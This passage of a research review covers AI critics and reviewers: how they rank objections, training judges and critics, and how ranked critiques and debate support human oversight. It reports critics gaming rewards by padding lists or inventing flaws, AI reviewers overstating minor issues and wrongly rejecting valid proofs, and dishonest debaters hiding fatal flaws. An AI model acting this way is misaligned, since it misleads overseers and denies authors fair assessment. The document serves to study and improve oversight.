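Even a badly ordered review can score high with this formula. Suppose a review lists one critical flaw and nine minor ones. It scores 1 if the critical flaw comes first, 0.93 if it comes second, and 0.87 if it comes last. An average of 0.97 could therefore mean that a quarter of such reviews put the critical flaw last and the rest put it first. A review with only critical flaws or only minor flaws scores 1 in any order.

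The categories also make the task easier. Critical flaws include mistakes in methods and proofs, while minor ones include typos and formatting problems, and almost any reviewer would rank a broken proof as more serious than a typo. Finding the load-bearing flaw usually requires comparing two substantive problems, such as a missing baseline and an invalid control group, and this score doesn't test that.

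### Whether reviews respond to the quality of a paper

If an AI reviewer can tell a fatal problem from a minor one, it should mark a larger share of its concerns as decisive on weak papers than on strong ones. In Jin's study, the shares were mostly similar for accepted and rejected papers. Claude Opus with the single prompt marked 49% of its concerns as decisive on accepted papers and 52% on rejected papers. MARG showed a larger difference, at 10% and 21%.

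*PRISM* had a similar result. Human reviewers found significantly more critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, but none of the five AI systems did. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems, since the human reviews helped decide which papers the conferences accepted.

Newer models seem to respond more to quality, at least in their overall scores. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to review 300 submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference. All three gave higher scores to accepted papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude had median scores of 6 out of 10 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones, the same as the human reviewers. Gemini's medians were higher, at 8 and 6.

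The models didn't distinguish the best accepted papers from the rest. Human reviewers gave a median score of 6.5 to papers the conference chose for talks and 5.3 to those it chose for posters, but each model gave both groups the same median. The models also criticized papers for missing comparisons with other methods more often than humans did, while humans were more concerned about computing costs.

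These scores cover whole papers, so they don't show whether the models judged individual concerns correctly. A model could give a strong paper a fair score and still exaggerate one of its weaknesses, or give a weak paper a low score for the wrong reason. In one case from Jin's study, AI Scientist and OpenAIReview both rejected a paper that the conference had rejected. AI Scientist found all three decisive concerns about the paper's content, while OpenAIReview found none of them and focused on notation.

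### What authors and reviewers thought at AAAI-26

The AAAI-26 conference tested AI reviews on real submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system based on GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review, in less than a day and for less than $1 per paper. Every paper also had human reviewers. The AI reviews were clearly labeled and gave no scores or recommendations.

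Authors, reviewers and senior committee members submitted 5,834 survey responses about human and AI reviews. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows some of the differences between the average ratings.

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raised points I had not considered | +0.61 |
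| It was thorough | +0.48 |
| It overemphasized minor issues | +0.38 |
| It made technical errors | +0.22 |
| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |

People therefore thought that the AI reviews were better at finding technical errors but worse at keeping minor issues in proportion. In the written comments, the most common criticism specific to the pilot was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Another frequent criticism was that they were too picky. One author, who was otherwise impressed, wrote that the review "sometimes leaned toward exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization".

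The system's design may have contributed to this. It checked the paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, then combined the results. This helped it find more planted errors than a single prompt did, but each stage's task encouraged finding faults, even in a strong paper. Some important points were also lost between the stages and the final review. The significance stage caught 53% of the significance errors that Biswas and colleagues planted, but only 45% appeared in the final review.

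Of the committee members who responded, 49% thought the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 47% thought it had found something a human would have struggled to catch. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

The survey was voluntary and drew only 575 responses from authors about AI reviews, even though almost 23,000 papers received one. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. Authors may also be quick to call a criticism of their own work minor. Still, general hostility to AI is unlikely to explain the complaints about minor issues, because the same people rated the AI reviews higher on most other questions.

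### LimitGen, an earlier test

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, tried to design a test that accounts for how serious a limitation is. Their LimitGen benchmark has 1,000 examples based on 500 papers about language technology. GPT-4o introduced a limitation into each example, for instance by removing an important comparison or replacing a suitable dataset with an unsuitable one. People then checked that this limitation had become the most serious problem with the affected aspect of the paper, such as its methods or experiments.

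Models had to list the main limitations of that aspect, and succeeded if the planted one was in their top three. By the automatic scoring, GPT-4o succeeded 52% of the time and people 86%. When human experts judged a sample, the figures were 46% and 82%.

The test was easier than ordinary reviewing in two ways. The models were told which aspect of the paper to criticize, and they could succeed by naming the right type of limitation. If the planted limitation was a missing comparison, a vague request for more comparisons could count. A second score, from 0 to 5, measured how specific the answer was and how closely it matched the planted limitation. GPT-4o averaged 1.34 and people averaged 3.52. Failed answers scored 0, so GPT-4o's successful answers averaged about 2.6 and the human ones about 4.1. GPT-4o was less specific even when it named the right type of problem.

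When GPT-4o could compare a paper with summaries of up to five related ones, its success rate rose from 52% to 64% by the automatic scoring, and from 46% to 62% by the experts' judgment. Weaker models gained less. Related papers can show which comparisons and datasets are normal in a field, the kind of knowledge GPT-5.2 lacked when it criticized the CERN paper.

GPT-4o is now a very old model, so the gap between it and people is weak evidence about current systems. The benefit of looking up related work may last longer, since newer models can also misjudge a field's norms.

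### Which conclusions hold up

The studies used different models and different definitions of a serious problem, and relied on different judges to identify one.

| Study | AI reviewers | What counts as serious | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Fixing it would meaningfully improve the paper | Scientists in the field |
| Jin | Four systems using Claude Opus or GPT-4o | It helped to cause the rejection | Area chairs |
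| *PRISM* | Five systems from 2024 and 2025 | It is a flaw of substance, such as a methodological error | A small language model |
| Biswas and colleagues | A system using GPT-5 | No fixed definition | Authors and committee members |

The same criticism could score well in one study and poorly in another. GPT-5.2 criticized the CERN paper for leaving out details of the method, and the scientist who knew the field considered this criticism irrelevant. A model judge without information about the norms of particle physics might have rated it critical, and a review that put it before a typo would then have scored well on prioritization.

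*Auditing AI peer reviewers* avoids this problem by leaving significance out of its benchmark, because there is usually no clear right answer. It also rates severity separately for each type of error, so a "severe" mathematical error and a "severe" citation error aren't necessarily equally serious.

The best-supported conclusion is that AI reviewers often exaggerate minor problems. The scientists' comments, the comparison with area chairs and the AAAI-26 survey all support it, even though they involve different papers, models and judges. PRISM's high prioritization scores don't contradict it, because a reviewer can prioritize methods over typos and still treat an ordinary limitation as fatal.

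There is also good evidence that AI reviewers find real problems that matter to authors. A higher share of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed the scientists' tests than of human reviewers' criticisms, but the best human reviewers made more criticisms that passed.

The evidence that AI reviewers don't invent critical flaws is much weaker. In Jin's study, OpenAIReview used a made-up counterexample to claim that a proof in an accepted paper had a fatal error. Claude Opus 4.5's false claim about the air-pollution paper would also have been a serious criticism if true.

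The newest models may no longer treat strong and weak papers alike. The overall scores from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that they distinguish the two, but nobody in these studies compared the individual concerns those models raised with the ones that decided whether each paper was accepted.

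## Prompting and training models to weigh objections

AI reviewers find many real problems but often exaggerate the small ones. A user can try to correct this with better instructions, and a developer can train the model to judge objections more accurately.

### A step-by-step procedure

The procedure below separates finding objections from weighing them. Its steps come from different lines of research, so there is little evidence about how well they work together. "Tested" means researchers have measured something close to the step, mostly on proofs, code or scientific papers.

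| Step | Instruction to the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the conclusion | Write the main claim in one sentence, no stronger than the author makes it. | Partly tested |
| 2. List what it needs | List the stated and unstated premises. Say which ones the conclusion can't do without. | Partly tested |
| 3. Draft objections separately | In several fresh conversations, write objections that each attack one premise or inference. | Tested |
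| 4. Check each against the text | Quote the passage under attack. Drop the objection if the author never made the claim or has already answered it. | Tested |
| 5. Grant the objection | Suppose the objection is completely right. How much support does the conclusion still have? | Only reasonable |
| 6. Try a repair | Make the smallest change that avoids the objection. Does the conclusion still follow? | Only reasonable |
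| 7. Rank | Rate from 0 to 1 how much of the argument each objection refutes, using rated examples as a guide. | Partly tested |
| 8. Keep the top few | Report at most three objections, and none if nothing serious is left. | Partly tested |

A councillor credits a speed limit with the fall in crashes on Mill Road, in a year when a bridge closure halved the traffic. The conclusion depends on the limit having caused the fall. If a critic grants the objection that the limit began two days later than the councillor said, the argument is unharmed. If the critic grants the objection about the bridge, the fall in crashes no longer supports the conclusion. The obvious repair is to count crashes per car, but that rate rose, showing that the road got more dangerous. The critic therefore ranks the bridge objection first, because the argument fails even after the repair.

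A critic needs both step 4 and step 5, because an objection that looks fatal when granted may still be false.

The evidence for steps 1 and 2 is indirect. Teo and colleagues' reviewing system, which outlined each paper before criticizing it, caught more planted errors than simpler systems did. Small models also improved at related tasks after training on reconstructing arguments. Neither result shows that listing premises improves a ranking.

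There is better evidence for drafting objections separately. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate checker easily found flaws. Asking for something specific also helps. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trained groups of AI agents to work together, the most useful reviews identified a counterexample, a recomputed number or a bug.

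When a model checks objections, it sometimes throws out good ones. *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) describes an agent that improves software for finding security holes, using a critic that points out likely false alarms. Of the 665 findings the agent removed in response, 97 were real vulnerabilities. A cautious user could ask the model to list the objections it dropped, with a reason for each.

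Mathematicians already make the distinction behind steps 5 and 6. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts sort the errors in model-written proofs into fatal ones, which break the overall argument, and recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. The experts had to read each proof to the end, because a harmless slip often comes before the fatal error. GPT-5.5 had trouble with this distinction even at its highest reasoning setting. It wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Telling the model to attempt a repair might have exposed some of these mistakes, but Kong and colleagues didn't test that instruction.

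For step 7, Cooper and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt can make models reason much more thoroughly and avoid some of their worst misjudgments. Rated objections to the *same* argument seem especially useful, but a user with a new argument won't have any and can use examples from other arguments instead.

The case for a short list comes partly from code review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI decides whether its automatic reviewer should show a comment to a programmer:

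value = (chance it is right × cost saved) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose an objection is 60% likely to be right and would save five hours of work. It takes half an hour to check and wastes another hour if it is wrong. Its value is 3 − 0.5 − 0.4, or 2.1 hours. Pointing out a typo that is certainly there, but saves one minute and takes two to check, has a value of minus one minute. The first term, the probability of being right times the hours saved, works much like strength times centrality, since the savings depend on how much rests on the disputed claim.

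Instructions can change how readily a reviewer reports a problem. Trębacz and colleagues tested instructions ranging from a request for only the most critical and certain problems to a request for as many findings as possible. With the stricter instructions, the reviewer raised fewer false alarms but missed more real bugs.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested whether expert ratings from Cooper and colleagues' dataset of objections could make Qwen 3.6-27B better at step 7.

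Judges usually reason in writing before they give a rating, and researchers average several attempts because the answers vary. This takes a lot of compute, and it makes training difficult because the experts left many ratings but few explanations to imitate. The researchers instead asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible digit before it writes one, so they used the probability-weighted average of the digits as the rating. If the model gives 70% to 2 and 30% to 3, the rating is 2.3. Qwen's weighted ranking error was only slightly higher without reasoning (0.108) than with it (0.100).

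Training only on the average would leave a loophole. A model that gave 50% to 0 and 50% to 9 would average 4.5, which looks right for a middling objection, though the model has treated the objection as either worthless or fatal. The researchers therefore trained the model to match a bell curve centered on the expert's rating. In symbols, if *r* is that rating on the digit scale, *p*(*d*) is the model's probability for digit *d*, and σ sets the width of the curve:

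target(*d*) is proportional to exp(−(*d* − *r*)² ÷ 2σ²)

loss = −[target(0) × log *p*(0) + … + target(9) × log *p*(9)]

With the illustrative values *r* = 2 and σ = 1, the target gives about 40% to the digit 2, 24% each to 1 and 3, and 5% each to 0 and 4. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target. The penalty is small if the model favors 3 and much larger if it favors 9, which makes sense because the experts themselves are unsure of the exact number.

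The researchers split the data into training and test objections in five ways, and training reduced the error on all five splits. After three passes through the training data, the model had closed about half the gap with Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also trained for longer on one split.

| Test error on one split | Before training | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
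|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run cut the English error by about half using only 262 training objections, but nobody has repeated it on the other four splits.

Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad objections. The share of nearly worthless model-written objections that the model rated 0.9 or above fell from 29% to zero. Lowering all scores could produce that drop, but it wouldn't explain the lower ranking error, because the objections would stay in the same order. Learning to mark down AI-sounding prose could improve both measures.

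The researchers used paraphrases and translations to test for this. When they reworded the objections, the trained model kept its advantage and gave almost the same ratings as before. The Mandarin results were less clear. After three passes, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits, but the longer run suggests that training had stopped too early. These tests make it unlikely that the model had just memorized English phrases, but it may still have relied on cues that survive both rewording and translation, such as an objection's length or the number of points it makes.

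The study also says less about ordering several serious objections, since most of the gain was on weak ones.

### CriticGPT

A judge rates objections that somebody else wrote. To train a critic that writes its own, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model writes several reviews of the same text, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes reviews like the high-scoring ones more likely. The critic therefore learns to do whatever the rule rewards, even if the developers didn't intend it.

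McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT. This was a version of GPT-4 trained to review computer code:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it during a review. They looked for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
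2. They compared several reviews of the code. They rated whether each one caught the bug, left out other serious problems, invented bugs or nitpicked.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write reviews that the reward model scored highly.

The inserted bugs gave contractors something definite to look for in a review. Critics trained without the bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which reviews were good.

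On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written reviews to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who had no review to read gave these answers similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

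But reviews that made more claims caught more bugs and also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate reviews and choosing the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticized

Suppose one review scores 2.0 and criticizes two passages, and another scores 1.6 and criticizes four. With a bonus of 0.1 for each criticized passage, the first review ranks higher, at 2.2 to 2.0. With a bonus of 0.3, the second ranks higher, at 2.8 to 2.6. The researchers could choose any point on this trade-off without retraining the critic, but they didn't know which point was best. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, but still far more than human reviewers did.

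### How critics game their rewards

The table uses the Mill Road argument to show what different rewards would teach a critic. It gives the reward for four imaginary reviews of the councillor's original argument, which fails because of the bridge.

| Review | Paid per objection | Paid per true objection | Paid for the right verdict | Paid for the right verdict with a real reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
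| Only the bridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four true but lesser points, verdict "sound" | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One invented fatal error, verdict "fails" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The four lesser points, then the bridge, verdict "fails" | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A critic model rewarded for each objection learns to write long lists and has no reason to avoid inventing faults. Rewarding only true objections discourages invention but encourages trivial ones, because a wrong date is easier to find and defend than a fatal flaw. Rewarding the right verdict removes the incentive to pad the list, but the critic can reach that verdict for a bad reason. If the reward depends on whether a reader changes their mind, the critic may learn to persuade readers that sound arguments are flawed.

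Models do exploit rewards like these. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers and criticize them. When they rewarded a model for the share of human criticisms it reproduced, it wrote too many criticisms and did worse on benchmarks. They then used F1, which also accounts for precision. Late in training, a model began repeating the same criticism, so the researchers told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

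They also found that right verdicts often came with bad reasons. When choosing between two answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed criticism in 26% of its correct choices, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34%. In one example, a model chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure and called both factually correct. The human critic chose the same answer because the other one contained historical errors.

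Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for making the same core criticisms as a person, and ignored nitpicks when scoring. Scoring is easier with a person's criticism for comparison. In a small test with 49 examples, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a criticism was sound 49% of the time on its own and 86% of the time when it could compare core points with a person's. The method depends on good human criticisms, although they also trained a model to predict the reward where none were available.

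### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

DeepSeekMath-V2 deals with bad reasons by checking the critic's work. Its verifier reads a proof, lists any flaws, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors, or 0 for a fatally flawed one. At first, Shao and colleagues rewarded the verifier only for using the right format and giving a score close to an expert's, so it could get the full reward on a flawed proof by inventing a flaw and giving the right score.

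They added a second model, the meta-verifier, which asks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward is:

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × quality of the reasons

Suppose a proof fails at step 7, so the expert scores it 0. Under the old rule, a verifier that also gives 0 would get a reward of 1, even if it invented an error in step 3. Now the verifier gets no reward if the meta-verifier rates its reasons 0. A verifier that gives 0 but reports only a real slip in notation should also lose reward, because the slip doesn't justify that score. The meta-verifier therefore checks how much a flaw matters as well as whether it exists.

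With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's reasons rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate. The meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write reasons that the meta-verifier rates highly.

Shao and colleagues later used the same check to label new proofs. The system wrote several independent analyses of each proof, and several meta-verification passes then voted on each analysis that reported a flaw. The lowest score counted only if enough analyses giving that score survived the vote. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human labeling, and the labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks. Steps 3 and 4 of the procedure follow the same pattern. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) also uses a meta-verification prompt to prepare training data, but not when the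 finished system solves problems.

Kong and colleagues measured how much rewarding good reasons helps. They trained a model to check proofs, adding one change at a time, and tested each version on 94 new proofs.

| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
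| Plus more difficult, mostly faulty proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Plus repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Plus eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding models for their reasons raised the share of invalid proofs they rejected by about five percentage points. That is fewer than five proofs on a test this small, so it is weak evidence by itself.

The repaired proofs made a much larger difference. The difficult proofs were mostly faulty, and training on them made the model reject more proofs, including valid ones. Kong and colleagues then had models fix faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired versions to the training data. Acceptance of valid proofs rose by almost 25 points, while rejection of invalid ones fell by less than three. A critic trained to find load-bearing flaws probably also needs sound and repaired arguments in its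 training data, to keep it from learning to reject valid ones.

In the last row, a proof is accepted only if all eight passes find it correct. If the passes were independent, a flaw that each had a 30% chance of catching would be caught 94% of the time, but a verifier that wrongly rejected 5% of valid proofs on each pass would reject 34% of them over eight. In practice, both rates rose much less, which suggests that repeated passes by the same model tend to make the same judgments.

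### Rewarding corrections

Another approach rewards a critic model when its objections help a second model improve its answer. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) does this by having a judge compare the original answer with the revision. Generic complaints should get little reward, since they give the second model nothing to fix.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this reward can make critics too cautious or too aggressive. They used math problems, whose answers they could check. When critics were rewarded whenever the revised answer was right, they learned to leave answers alone, which protected the right ones but fixed too few of the wrong ones. Another rule gave a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. Critics trained on it fixed more errors but let too many right answers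 become wrong.

The numbers help explain the aggression. The critic risks 0.2 to gain 1. If an objection is as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one, the critic gains on average by objecting whenever the answer has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong.

*Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic in two stages. The first rewards it only for judging correctly whether an answer is right. The second also rewards it for successful revisions. On a set of competition problems, a small Qwen model got 36.9% right without a critic, 46.1% with the best competing critic and 48.6% with this one. This critic judged answers correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the competing one. Skipping the first stage lowered the final result by only one point, so rewarding correct judgments throughout may matter more than the order of the stages.

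Other designs adjust the rewards. *ReCrit* (2026) sets a separate reward for each of the four possible changes, including a penalty for turning a right answer wrong. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for sarcasm detection, rewards feedback only if it produces a correction that the researchers can verify. Some critics also avoid drifting to an extreme. The model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) marked 23% of reasoning steps as wrong, close to the estimated true share of 19%.

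These rewards are harder to use for philosophical or political arguments, because nobody can look up whether the revised argument is right. They also don't require the critic to put the most important objection first.

A reward could do this directly by adding the weight of the first objection and subtracting a penalty for each one listed. With a penalty of 0.05, a review that mentions only the bridge would score 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. A review that starts with the complaint about slower journeys and puts the bridge last of five would score 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. This idea is untested, and it requires a judge that estimates weights accurately. The fine-tuned Qwen model is a possible starting point, but its developers expect that models trained to score well with such a judge would find ways to exploit its mistakes.

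### Reviews for people and rewards for training

The best critic for training another model may be a poor one for people to use. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an automatic check during training should catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. But programmers will ignore or switch off a reviewer that wastes their time, so OpenAI let its public code reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms. It also gave the reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run code, which helped it both catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

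By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many comments were worth reading, but not how many were important, since fixing a trivial point can take less time than arguing about it.

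## What ranked objections do for human oversight of AI

A person supervising an AI system may have time to check three objections to its work, but not thirty. At the pace of Cooper and colleagues' experts, checking thirty would take 2.5 to 7.5 hours. The order of the objections therefore affects which flaws the overseer sees.

### How much a low rank costs

Suppose an AI system has written a plan with one fatal flaw, and a critic has raised thirty objections. One describes the flaw and the other 29 are false alarms. The overseer has an hour and needs 20 minutes per objection, so they read the top three in order and stop at the first one that seems fatal. Let *s* be the chance that the overseer accepts the real objection after checking it, and *a* the chance that they accept a false alarm. If the real objection is in position *r*, and *r* is 3 or less, then:

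chance of catching the flaw = (1 − *a*)ʳ⁻¹ × *s*

If *r* is more than 3, the chance is zero. The table uses invented values for two overseers.

| Outcome | Careful overseer (*s* = 0.8, *a* = 0.1) | Less reliable overseer (*s* = 0.6, *a* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the flaw if it is 1st | 80% | 60% |
| Catches the flaw if it is 2nd | 72% | 42% |
| Catches the flaw if it is 3rd | 65% | 29% |
| Catches the flaw if it is 4th or lower | 0% | 0% |
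| Rejects a sound plan after checking one false alarm | 10% | 30% |
| Rejects a sound plan after checking up to three | 27% | 66% |

Rushing through the whole list doesn't help much. Suppose the careful overseer spends two minutes on each of the thirty objections and becomes as unreliable as the second overseer. If the list is in random order, the chance of catching the flaw is about 7%, the same as for a careful overseer who reads only the first three. Moving the real objection to the top would raise the careful overseer's chance to 80%.

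False alarms do harm even when the plan deserves rejection. An overseer who accepts one will reject the plan for the wrong reason, and whoever wrote the plan may then fix the wrong part.

Ranking objections helps only if the critic found the flaw. GPT-5 put the planted error in its top three for 19% of the FLAWS papers, so even the careful overseer would have caught it in at most 15% of them.

### Early evidence that critiques help

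*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws. The researchers trained a model at OpenAI to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. Workers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques, ranked by the model's estimate of how helpful each was.

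In some of the summaries, another worker had planted a flaw to mislead readers. Workers with critiques found this flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone. They also wrote more criticisms overall, and about the same share were valid (71% with help and 73% without). The largest increase was in minor criticisms, but they also found more major and critical problems.

This is good evidence that critiques help, but it doesn't show that the order mattered, because nobody saw an unsorted list. The workers had as much time as they wanted, whereas time is an overseer's main constraint. Summaries are also fairly easy for people to check. OpenAI later used a similar approach for code with CriticGPT.

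### Flaws that models recognize but don't state

Saunders and colleagues also found that a model could recognize a bad summary without being able to say what was wrong with it. They had the model write two summaries and chose between them using two methods. In the first, the model chose the summary it rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticized both summaries, people judged how serious each valid criticism was, and the summary with the less serious criticism was chosen. If the model could explain every flaw it recognized, the second method should have worked about as well as the first.

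The first method chose better summaries, by about the same margin for small and large models. On simpler tasks, it also did better on a logic puzzle but did worse on addition and reading comprehension.

Some of the gap on summaries may arise because the model has reason to doubt a summary without knowing of any specific flaw it could report. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize the writing style of a worker whose summaries tend to be poor.

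*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) introduces five datasets that can measure recognizing a flaw separately from explaining it. Each has sound and flawed answers to difficult questions, with expert notes on the errors. The last column comes from a 2026 update with newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

| Dataset | Questions | Source of the flaws | Who checked them | Errors the best model identified |
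|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 on medicine | GPT-4's own reasoning | Two clinicians per question | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 on advanced science | GPT-4 drafts, most of them revised by experts to fool non-experts | Scientists, mostly with PhDs | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA | 95, mostly on mathematics and science | Errors that GPT-4 inserted | The researchers | 87% |
| Python650 | 648 on programming | Bugs that GPT-4 inserted, and its misleading arguments about code | Two programmers per question | 77% |
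| CELS | 113 on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for opposite answers | At least two experts per sentence | 82–87% |

The Python650 figure is for faults in the arguments about code, since the dataset has no notes on the bugs themselves.

When Recchia and colleagues tested the newer models, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but worse than both at identifying the error. An overseer who trusted GPT-4o's verdict would often have received the wrong explanation.

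Part of the shortfall comes from the answer keys. On the science questions, a model had to name the first error, and people can disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Even when o3 saw the correct solution beside the flawed one, it matched the experts' choice only 79% of the time. The best model without this help reached 69%, so its true shortfall is probably smaller than the 31 points this score implies.

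The hardest errors to identify were in arguments that reached the right verdict about a piece of code for the wrong reason. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these arguments, and human programmers identified it in 26%. A critic could correctly say that a plan fails but point the overseer to the wrong part of it.

These models are no longer current, but Yang and Wang tested newer ones and found a related gap between noticing a flaw and reporting it.

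### Why debate depends on finding the faulty step

In debate, a second AI system looks for flaws in the first one's argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models by having two of them argue in short turns before a person, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for its weakest point.

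*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another attacks it. The attacker claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the calculation step by step, and the attacker disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the program runs on a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the code.

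The judge sees only a small part of the work, so the attacker has to lead the debate to the error. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of them wrong, and the debaters halve the disputed part in each round. After ten rounds, one step is left. An attacker who knows where the error is can always reach it. One who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, and otherwise the judge sees a correct step and sides with the author. A generic objection is useless because the debaters can't use it to choose which half to examine.

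Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much debate could add in principle. A judge with limited time can directly check answers to problems in NP, a class whose answers have proofs short enough to verify quickly. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class. PSPACE includes questions that may have no short proof, such as who wins certain long games. In a small experiment, agents debated what handwritten digit an image showed, and a program that saw only six pixels judged the debate. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

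The theory assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the error. Real debaters can't.

### Wrong arguments with no flaw that anyone can find

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that the original debate proposal treated a failure to refute an argument as reliable evidence for it. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem with this in *Debate update*. In tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both sides may know that the argument is wrong without being able to say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

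In the standard example, a number with a thousand digits is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no one knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one range must contain a factor, but the honest debater doesn't know which. The dishonest debater can divide whichever range the honest one chooses in the same way.

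Every claim in the argument is load-bearing, since a factor in any range would refute it. The honest debater can rebut the conclusion with the quick test, but the debate requires undermining a particular claim, which the debater can't do. In this case, a judge could run the test. Outside mathematics, the honest debater may have only a well-founded suspicion that something in a long argument is wrong.

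One solution is to require the author to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. In the programming example, the author would have to document every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate is supposed to avoid this work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that some arguments would also be too long for an AI system to write out in full, even when the system's own reasoning was short.

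### Arguing about probabilities

Prover-estimator debate lets the critic express doubt without locating the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the critic, called the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim and marks its probability as too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

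Suppose a wrong argument has ten steps, exactly one of them is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each step a 90% chance of being true, and adds that exactly one is false, so the whole argument fails. To win, the prover has to find a bad estimate. If it picks a step at random and says that 90% is too low, it will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time. The tenth time, it will have picked the false step and lose 0.9. On average, it gains nothing:

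0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

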